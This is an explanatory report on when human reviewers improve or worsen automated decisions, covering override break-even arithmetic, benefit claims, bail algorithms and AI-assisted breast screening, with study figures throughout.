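Suppose an agency uses software to decide 10,000 benefit claims, and its reviewers wrongly override 2 per cent of correct decisions. If the software gets 6 per cent of claims wrong, it makes 600 errors and 9,400 correct decisions. The reviewers wrongly override 188 of the correct ones, so they have to catch at least 188 of the 600 errors, or 31 per cent, to avoid increasing the total number of errors. If the agency buys better software that gets only 2 per cent wrong, there are 200 errors to catch, and the reviewers wrongly override 196 of the 9,800 correct decisions. They now have to catch 98 per cent of the errors to do the same. If the software's error rate falls below about 1.96 per cent, even reviewers who catch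 every error will add more errors than they remove.

The reviewers in this example are no worse than before, but they have fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. In practice, their catch rate is also likely to fall, because people are worse at spotting rare errors, making it even harder for review to reduce harm.

Wrong overrides get less attention than missed errors, but reducing them can help a great deal. If the reviewers wrongly overrode only 0.5 per cent of the better software's correct outputs, they would spoil 49 decisions and would need to catch only about 25 per cent of its errors to offset these. However, a reviewer who becomes more willing to disagree with the software will probably both catch more errors and spoil more correct decisions.

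Bail decisions provide some evidence on overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases in a large US city where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency would not count as a mistake. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random.

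The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, so an agency could not have identified them from their override rates. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. An agency should therefore apply the break-even rule to individual reviewers where it has enough cases, because a few reviewers' overrides may be worth keeping even if the average reviewer's are not.

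### Giving some errors more weight

The rule so far treats all errors as equally harmful. If an uncaught error does k times as much harm as a wrong override, review reduces harm when

kde > f(1 − e),

so the required catch rate is k times lower. With k = 5, the reviewers of the better software need to catch about 20 per cent of its errors instead of 98 per cent.

An agency might be in this position if it reviews only refusals. Missing an error there leaves an eligible person without money, whereas a wrong override pays someone who isn't entitled to it. If the agency reviews only approvals, a missed error is a wrong payment and a wrong override takes money from an eligible person. With the same error rates and a wrong refusal still five times as harmful as a wrong payment, reviewers would have to catch 490 per cent of the errors to avoid adding to the harm. That is impossible, so reviewers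 who reduce harm by checking refusals could increase it by checking approvals.

Medical researchers do a similar calculation when they assess whether a diagnostic test is worth using. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* defines a test's net benefit as

(true positives/n) − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p),

where p is the risk at which a clinician would decide to act. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a cancer that is four times as harmful to miss as an unnecessary invasive procedure is to perform. The patient should have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent.

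When a reviewer overrides the software, correcting an error counts as a true positive and overriding a correct decision counts as a false positive. If a missed error is five times as harmful as a wrong override, the reviewer should override whenever there is more than a one-in-six chance that the software is wrong. A careful reviewer will therefore knowingly make many wrong overrides. A high rate of wrong overrides, f, is not necessarily a sign of carelessness, and an agency that punishes every one may push its reviewers into missing the errors it cares about most.

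Review also costs money. In Lonkar's version of the rule, reviewing a case is worthwhile only if

q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the probability that the output is correct, r the probability that the case is still wrong after review, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. Put another way, the net number of errors removed per case has to exceed c/L. If a review costs $20 and the agency values the harm of a wrong decision at $2,000, its reviewers have to remove at least one error, net of those they add, for every 100 claims they check. With the older software and a catch rate of 50 per cent, they would remove 300 errors and add 188 over 10,000 claims. That is a net gain of 112, which barely justifies the expense.

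### Checking only the doubtful cases

An agency does not have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Under selective review, it sends only some cases to a person, using a rule such as low machine confidence. Take the better software again, with 200 errors in 10,000 claims, and reviewers who catch half the errors they see and wrongly override 2 per cent of correct outputs:

| Policy | Errors corrected | Wrong overrides | Errors left |
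|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Review all 10,000 claims | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| Review 1,000 claims at random | 10 | 20 | 210 |
| Review 1,000 flagged claims that contain 120 errors | 60 | 18 | 158 |

Selective review works here because 12 per cent of the decisions on flagged claims are wrong, so reviewers need to catch only about 15 per cent of those errors to correct as many decisions as they spoil. The other 9,000 claims contain 80 errors. If the reviewers checked those claims too, they would spoil about 178 correct decisions, so checking them would do more harm than good even if the reviewers caught all 80 errors.

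The result depends heavily on how the agency selects cases for review. Software that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer will not flag it, and these missed errors may include the odd ones that a person would have spotted at once. The cases it flags may be hard for people too, so reviewers might catch fewer than half the errors in them. In the example, review could still reduce harm with a somewhat lower catch rate, because the break-even rate is so low.

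Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested selective review in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the uncertain statements to people. Showing those people the AI's assessment made almost no further difference. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This is roughly what one would expect from the break-even rule, since a more accurate model leaves fewer errors for people to correct.

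SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, is a larger practical example, in which caseworkers make many mistakes even when no machine is involved. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs the programme, reports a payment error rate of 10.62 per cent for the 2025 fiscal year (USDA, 2026). This is the amount overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits, so it can't be used directly as e, which is measured in cases. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits.

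*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated how states could get their payment error rates below 6 per cent by checking some cases before paying. One method used a statistical risk score to choose which files to check. Another added an AI tool that would point the reviewer to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that did not match a payslip. The tool could not flag income from a job that the applicant had never mentioned. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 per cent, 26 fell below it with both methods together, 25 with risk scores alone and 19 with AI flags alone. Where risk scores reached the target both alone and combined with AI flags, using them alone typically cost about seven times as much.

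Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer who followed a correct flag would take five minutes and fix the error 80 per cent of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a file would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. The advantage persisted when these figures changed, but nobody has yet shown that an AI tool can flag SNAP errors this reliably. The simulation also contains no wrong overrides, since each check either corrects an error or changes nothing. Including them would probably worsen the results of the method that checks the most correct files, which is probably the one without flags. But Chohlas-Wood also assumed that one flag in five was false, and a false flag could persuade a reviewer to change a correct payment.

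### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the two sides of the break-even rule opportunity and risk. Opportunity is the share of all cases in which the person is right and the machine is wrong, and risk is the share in which the person is wrong and the machine is right. If the person's answer always replaced the machine's, opportunity would equal de and risk would equal f(1 − e), so accuracy would improve only if opportunity were greater than risk.

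A perfect selector, which always chose the right answer when either the reviewer or the machine had it, would gain the whole opportunity and avoid the risk. Its advantage over the better of the two alone equals the smaller of opportunity and risk. This advantage measures complementarity, which depends on the reviewer and the machine failing on different cases.

The researchers collected answers to 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited online. Many of the questions resembled overseeing an AI system, such as judging whether a model was lying or whether a plan for a household robot was unsafe. The researchers treated the most common answer among three people as a human committee's answer. Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3 per cent of the questions correctly and the committees 62.5 per cent. Only the committee was right on 12.7 per cent of the questions (the opportunity), and only Sonnet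 was right on 15.5 per cent (the risk). A perfect selector, which picks the correct answer whenever either gives it, would therefore have scored 78.0 per cent.

Sonnet got 34.7 per cent of the questions wrong, and the committees were right on 36.7 per cent of those, which is their catch rate. To break even as a replacement for Sonnet, they would have needed a catch rate of about 45 per cent.

Shi and colleagues then tried two ways of helping people. In one, Sonnet provided three candidate answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares the committees' answers with those the same models gave on their own. The shares in the middle column, and Gemini's own accuracy, follow from the published results:

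| Committee and model | Right where the model was wrong | Wrong where the model was right | Committee accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 24% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 20.6% | 16% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 21.8% | 11% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

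Both kinds of help made people less likely to make errors when the model was right, but also much less likely to correct the model's errors. With Sonnet's candidates, the lost corrections outweighed the errors avoided. When the first candidate was wrong and another was right, people rarely picked the right one. On questions about lying, they did so only 11 per cent of the time. A perfect selector working with these committees would have scored about 72 per cent instead of 78.

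With Gemini's smaller questions, by contrast, the committees did about a point better than Gemini alone. That would be synergy, but a fragile case, because close to half of the improvement came from questions about bias and fairness, which made up only 3 per cent of the total. The result also shows that a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily make decisions worse overall, because wrong overrides may fall by more.

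The remaining option was to choose between the model's answer and a person's, whether or not the person had been assisted. The selection rules tested used signals such as the model's stated confidence and how consistently it answered. Across 260 combinations of question set, signal and type of committee, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Choosing well could have improved results, but the rules could not identify the questions on which to trust the person.

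Their results still give a reason to prefer a person to a second model as a checker. People's errors correlated with models' errors at about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 78 to 79 per cent for a person paired with a model, and 75 per cent for the two models.

None of these rates applies directly to a benefits office. The participants were not trained caseworkers, and the records do not show that the researchers assigned them to the different kinds of help at random. The researchers also chose tasks that were hard for models, which is why the error rate is so far above the 2 per cent in the earlier example. At that 2 per cent rate, a committee that went wrong on 24 per cent of the model's correct answers would add far more errors than it could remove.

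In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the machine was clearly better than the people. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9 per cent for human majorities. The opportunity was 8.9 per cent, which implies a risk of about 28 per cent. At that risk, people replacing the model would have had to correct about nine in ten of its errors to match its accuracy. The best selection rule reached 69.3 per cent by using the model's answer almost every time, and the study was much too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from zero.

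Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7 per cent. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Unlike Shi's candidate answers, this help did not measurably reduce people's ability to correct the model. But in both studies, people benefited mainly by accepting correct suggestions.

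Other designs may do better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for checking whether a court should rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without it and finished 24 to 34 per cent faster. They were better at rejecting flawed requests, with no sign that they missed more of what they were looking for. This is good evidence of augmentation, but the break-even rule also requires comparing people who use the tool with the tool working alone.

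### What control costs in errors

An agency may want to keep a decision under human control for the reasons discussed earlier, even if this makes it less accurate. The extra errors it accepts are the accuracy cost of control. Suppose the agency can handle its 10,000 claims in three ways (the figures are invented):

- Officers decide every claim with software's help and make 500 errors.
- A restricted machine decides, using only facts that the claimant and a reviewer can see and giving a traceable reason for each refusal. After review, 300 errors remain, of which 100 are distinctive machine errors.
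- An unrestricted machine uses any pattern that improves its predictions, and makes 200 errors that are hard to explain.

Compared with the unrestricted machine, the restricted one makes 100 more errors and the officers make 300 more. The officers make 500 ordinary errors, while the restricted machine makes 200 ordinary errors and 100 strange ones, such as refusing someone because a date was in an unfamiliar format. By choosing the restricted machine over the officers, the agency would accept 100 strange errors to avoid 300 ordinary ones. That seems a good exchange unless the strange errors do at least three times as much harm on average, which could happen if nobody were able to correct them.

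Appeals could change the ranking. Suppose they correct 60 per cent of the restricted machine's errors, because claimants can see what went wrong and a strange error is obvious to anyone who opens the file, but only 20 per cent of the unrestricted machine's, because claimants do not know what to challenge. The restricted machine is then left with 120 uncorrected errors and the unrestricted one with 160, even though the restricted machine made 50 per cent more errors to begin with. If appeals also corrected 60 per cent of the officers' errors, 200 would remain, so an agency that insisted on officers would be accepting 80 more uncorrected errors than with the restricted machine.

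This ranking depends on how quickly appeals are decided. A claimant who wins an appeal after three months may already have lost her home. Let h be the harm of an error that is corrected on appeal, as a fraction of the harm of one that stands. The total harm is 120 + 180h for the restricted machine and 160 + 40h for the unrestricted one, so the unrestricted machine does less harm when h is above about 0.29. A slow appeals office can therefore eliminate the advantage of a system that people can challenge, even if the office gets every ruling right.

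Appeals also produce wrong overrides. If 2,000 correctly refused claimants appealed against the restricted machine's decisions, and the appeals office wrongly reversed 2 per cent of those refusals, that would add 40 errors. This would cancel the restricted machine's whole advantage over the unrestricted one, assuming that few people appealed against the unrestricted machine's decisions. Appeals also do little about wrong payments, since people who receive too much rarely complain. The 60 per cent figure is therefore plausible only if most of the errors are refusals or underpayments.

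The number of extra errors accepted in exchange for control also changes over time. If the unrestricted machine improved to 100 errors and everything else stayed the same, 80 would stand after appeals, fewer than under either alternative. An agency that chose control when it added no errors would then be accepting 40 more errors to keep it, and should reconsider whether control is worth that many.

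### Where the numbers stop helping

All these calculations assume that somebody knows the right answer. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets in which at least 90 per cent of the reference answers were accurate. That standard is sensible, but it allows up to 10 per cent of the reference answers to be wrong, which is close to the 12.7 per cent of questions on which people seemed to correct the model. On some of those questions, the model may have been right and the people may have made the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer key. Benefits offices have the same difficulty. If auditors misjudge 1 per cent of 10,000 files, they misclassify 100 claims, when only 200 of the machine's outputs are wrong. Lonkar suggests keeping the original judgements when two auditors disagree, and recording a file as ambiguous when the evidence does not support a single answer.

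In bail cases, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released. Because defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random, Angelova and colleagues could measure how misconduct changed as judges released more people, and extend the pattern to those whom stricter judges had detained. When they used only the best and worst possible assumptions about the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. The finding that 90 per cent did worse depends on the extrapolation, which held up when the researchers tried several versions of it.

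The weight k accounts for unequal harms only on average. A wrongly refused claimant with no savings may suffer much more than one with savings. SNAP's error rate counts a dollar underpaid the same as a dollar overpaid, although going short of food is usually worse than receiving too much help. Chohlas-Wood notes that the simulation does not measure whether review would reduce wrongful refusals, and that reviewers might delay payments or demand more documents. A state could therefore get below 6 per cent by making the programme harder to use. Averages can also hide who benefits from review. If reviewers mostly catch errors in the files of people who explain themselves well, total harm may fall even though other claimants get only the wrong overrides. Calculating d and f separately for each group would reveal this.

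Some departures from the machine's output are not errors. A caseworker who pays a claimant in desperate circumstances, although the ordinary rule excludes her, may be using discretion that the agency gave him, but an auditor who compares the result with the rule will record a wrong override. If 50 of the 196 wrong overrides in the first example were of this kind, the true number would be 146, and the reviewers would need to catch 73 per cent of the machine's errors instead of 98 per cent. The agency has to decide which departures it authorises before it measures f, or it will count permitted exceptions as reviewers' mistakes. This is easier for bail because the judges in that city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct.

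Other values cannot be expressed as a number of errors. Someone who believes that only a person may take away another person's liberty will not change their mind because a machine makes 50 fewer mistakes. An agency that accepts this view can rule out the arrangements that violate it and use the calculation to choose among the rest.

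## Choosing between automating a decision and assisting the person who makes it

After an agency rules out the arrangements it finds unacceptable, it usually still has several to choose from, since software can do anything from sorting papers to issuing refusals. The choice depends partly on how well people decide with a machine's help. Researchers have studied this most closely in medical imaging and criminal courts, with quite different results.

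### Seven levels of machine authority

The table lists seven arrangements, ordered roughly by how much of the decision the machine's output determines. The responsible person is whoever has enough power and information to be fairly held accountable for the decision, who may be someone other than the person the law names.

| Arrangement | Who is responsible | Skill the person keeps | Errors to expect |
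|---|---|---|---|
| Information only: the machine finds or sorts material | The person who decides | Judgement, with less practice at searching | The person's own, plus facts the machine left out or made up |
| Advice after the person has recorded a judgement | The person | All of it | Mostly the person's own, including good advice ignored |
| Advice before the person judges | The person, if they have time to check it | Checking advice more than forming a view | Machine errors that the person copies |
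| Independent second reader, with disagreements going to an arbitrator | The arbitrator for disagreements, the organisation for the rest | Full reading of every case | Cases both get wrong, and disagreements settled wrongly |
| The machine decides easy cases and refers the rest | The organisation for easy cases, the person for the rest | Hard cases, with less sense of ordinary ones | Confident machine errors that nobody sees |
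| The machine may grant, but only a person may refuse | The organisation for grants, the person for refusals | Judging doubtful claims | Wrong grants, and refusals that echo the machine's doubts |
| Full automation with appeal | The organisation, and an appeals officer for each ruling | Reconsidering disputed cases | Machine errors that nobody appeals, possibly in large numbers |

Lawyers who defend people who can't afford to hire one seem most comfortable with AI that only supplies information. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of this work in the United States. The interviewees saw the most promise in software that transcribes and summarises large volumes of digital evidence, and the least in using it for courtroom work or defence strategy. The lawyer still decides what the evidence means, but a lawyer who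 reads only a summary of forty hours of jail calls won't notice if it leaves out a call, so somebody has to listen to a sample of the original recordings.

Asking for the person's own judgement before showing the advice keeps their skill in use, but it saves no time and people may hardly use the advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their predictions about reoffending in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's. Showing the advice first can make people rely on it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports a small test in which British breast-screening readers found a median of 71 per cent of certain cancers unaided, but 39 per cent with prompts from an AI that had missed those cancers.

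An AI that reads scans independently can't influence the human reader, but someone has to settle their disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past scans from 50,000 women in England's screening programme to estimate what would happen if AI replaced one of two human readers. The results were about as good as with two human readers. When 22 readers arbitrated the disputed cases, they overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its correct warnings about women who later turned out to have cancer. An agency that adopts this arrangement therefore needs to train its arbitrators as carefully as it tests its software.

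Full automation exists in medicine too. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected the disease in 87.2 per cent of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not. A specialist who examines the people it flags can correct the false alarms, but the software misses about one in eight people with the disease, and they have no reason to question the result.

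### When the machine may grant but only a person may refuse

Under a grant-but-not-refuse rule, software can approve claims by itself but must send the rest to a caseworker. Most claimants get a quick answer, and no one loses a benefit unless a person decides it. This rule fits most arguments for human decision-making better than one that sends caseworkers only the uncertain cases, because software could then wrongly refuse a claim with high confidence without a caseworker seeing it.

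Letting software grant claims while requiring a person to approve denials assumes that a wrong grant does little harm. For a small benefit, that is usually right, although having to repay the money later can hurt the claimant. In other decisions, the harm falls on someone else. If a court let software release defendants but required a judge to approve every detention, the harm from a wrong release would fall on any victim of the released defendant.

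Breast screening shows how the same rule can protect against the less serious error. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial in which software could clear low-risk scans that no radiologist had read, while only people could recall a woman for more tests. That arrangement protects women from being recalled by a machine. But missing a cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall, and here the software could miss one with nobody checking. (The women in the trial were safe from this, because two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way for comparison.)

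A rule meant to prevent missed cancers would let the AI flag a scan for closer review but never clear one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that tried this. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a scan with a high AI score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it adds work, whereas the Spanish design removes work. Before adopting an asymmetric rule, an organisation should therefore identify which decision would do the most harm if wrong and let only people make it.

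The rule also changes which cases caseworkers see. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claimants are entitled to a benefit. The software grants 720 claims, 10 of them wrongly, and refers the other 280 to caseworkers. Of those 280 claimants, 190 are entitled, so a caseworker who takes a referral as a sign that the claim should fail would start with the wrong assumption about two-thirds of the time. A simple precaution is to add some claims the software would have granted to the caseworkers' queue, without marking them. A referral is then weaker evidence against a claim, and the caseworkers keep seeing ordinary files.

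### People and machines together, compared with either alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons in total. To pool experiments that used different scales, the researchers expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

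On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as they do in most high-stakes decisions. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average difference was positive (g = 0.19) but could have been due to chance.

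The results depended most on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same experiment show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

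In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

Which of the hotel figures an agency should compare depends on whether it is free to automate. If the law or its own principles require a person to decide, the AI is a great help, because it raises accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent. If the agency may automate, keeping people in charge lowers accuracy from 73 to 69 per cent.

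These findings apply mainly to systems in which the machine gives its input and a person then makes the final decision, which made up more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily have been negative.

Those experiments also used older AI, but newer systems show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analysed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results on both measures were better in experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. AI agents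 searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong.

Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons tested the human-AI combination against the better of the two alone, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) identifies a similar limitation, that most of what researchers know concerns the net effect of giving people AI. An organisation reading that a tool "improves performance" should check whether the study tested the tool alone.

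### Whether people can learn when to trust a machine

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. They reexamined the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the papers had experiments that gave participants the right answer after each case.

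The combination did slightly better than the better of the two in experiments with this feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse in those without it (g = −0.17), but neither effect was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output. Explanations were associated with a clear loss without feedback (g = −0.31) and an apparent gain with it (g = 0.30). This is likely because an explanation helps only people who have learned which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

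The evidence is tentative because only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations, and no experiment varied feedback alone. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with case-by-case data, in which participants learned to follow a better AI over time only when they had informative signals.

Many people who make high-stakes decisions get little feedback of this kind, and what they get is often one-sided. Judges get it only for the defendants they release, and caseworkers hear about wrong refusals mainly when claimants appeal. An agency could give caseworkers better feedback by having experts re-examine a random sample of files and showing them the results. This would be expensive, but it would also produce the error rates the agency needs for the break-even rule.

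### Breast screening with AI

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every scan, though fewer than one in 100 shows signs of cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could help decide which scans need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readers or to a process in which software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, about 90 per cent of the total, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

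With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent less reading. The rate of false alarms was the same. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new process if the confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which it narrowly did.

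ecancer, a medical news site, presented this as a 12 per cent reduction in cancers diagnosed in the following years. That is the best single estimate, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18 per cent. The trial gives good evidence that having fewer people read each scan did not make screening much worse, and weaker evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

The gain in detection is hard to interpret. Each group had about 53,000 women. Screening found roughly 74 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other extra cancers at a later screening. Some might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure how often this happened, or deaths from breast cancer.

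Programmes elsewhere have had broadly similar results, although only the Swedish one randomised women. The German and Danish figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*:

| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | With AI | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | 5.0 | 6.4 | 44% less reading |
| Spain, with low-risk scans unread | 6.3 | 7.3 | 64% less reading, 15% more recalls |
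| Germany (PRAIM) | 5.7 | 6.7 | Recalls about the same |
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | 34% less reading, about 21% fewer recalls |

The Spanish trial failed its own test for recalls because they rose more than its designers had allowed. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the scans. The extra recalls came from that third, since the software could clear women but not recall them. The increase occurred only with ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which images the breast from several angles, recalls and detection stayed about the same.

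None of the results in the table shows whether people and AI did better together than the AI would have done alone. The ScreenTrustCAD study comes closer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with AI as the other reader found 4 per cent more cancers and the AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. This would be a small synergy in detection, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, and the figures leave out women recalled who did not have cancer.

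Sánchez suggests that assistance works in screening because the software points to a specific place on an image and a radiologist can check it quickly. Checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial that fits this explanation, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4, the leading model in 2023. Those with access had a median score of 76 per cent and those without had 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit. More capable models have appeared since, but a better model helps physicians only if they can tell when to accept its answers.

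England began a larger trial, called EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every scan (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026), so the trial is closer to the Swedish design than to the Spanish one. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*).

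### Losing the skill to work unaided

A person who relies on a machine every day may get worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study of doctors that measured this directly. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

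The comparison covered 1,443 procedures and was not randomised. Doctors might have used the AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, or the mix of patients might have changed in some other way. The study also can't show whether the loss lasts. Still, a drop of a fifth among experienced doctors is large enough to take seriously.

Even at face value, it does not make the AI a bad idea. In a randomised trial, a similar tool raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, a gain of 14.4 points. If doctors gain 14.4 points when the tool is on and lose 6 when it is off, they find more adenomas overall unless it is off in more than about 70 per cent of procedures. Another trial found a gain of only 8.8 points, which would lower that threshold to about 60 per cent. (The trials and the Polish study involved different patients, so these are rough figures.)

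This loss of skill matters more for oversight than for the average result. A doctor who has stopped finding adenomas unaided is less able to notice when the software starts missing them. Caseworkers who see only the claims that software refers to them could lose their skill in the same way, and new staff might never acquire it. An organisation can keep some cases for people to decide without the machine and compare their results over time. These cases take longer, so it has to budget staff time for them instead of cutting staff by the full amount of time the software saves.

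### What happened when judges got risk scores

Much of the enthusiasm for algorithms in bail decisions comes from a simulation that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, Kleinberg's team trained an algorithm on past cases and estimated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. It could have reduced crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

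The judges seem to have lost accuracy mainly because they were inconsistent. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. A model that learned to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual criteria consistently.

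Ashesh Rambachan later used the same data to study how much of the judges' work an algorithm should take over. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes was better than leaving every decision to them. Letting it decide every case could be better or worse, depending on how one weighed crime against detention.

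In practice, courts have given judges the scores as advice, and the gains have been much smaller. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges received recommendations in some cases from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that adds up points for nine factors such as age and criminal record. Judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but they wrongly released or wrongly restricted people about as often with them as without them, with no significant difference. Judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway, so the recommendations changed fewer decisions than the 70 per cent suggests.

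The gap between the simulation and the trial is only partly explained by judges ignoring good advice. The simulated algorithm was also a more sophisticated model than the PSA, and researchers who compared the PSA's recommendations with judges' unaided decisions found that the PSA was needlessly harsh more often. Following it more closely might therefore have made judges' decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, found that the algorithm in their bail study was more accurate than most of the judges who overrode it, so the case for or against using algorithms in bail depends on the specific algorithm.

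Sentencing has given similar results. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and were more lenient or harsher depending on factors such as the offender's age, employment and marital status. Black offenders received longer sentences than the tool's recommendations would suggest. The tool's influence declined over the years. A review of 22 observational studies found small falls in both imprisonment and reoffending after courts or other agencies introduced risk tools, but more than half had a serious risk of bias.

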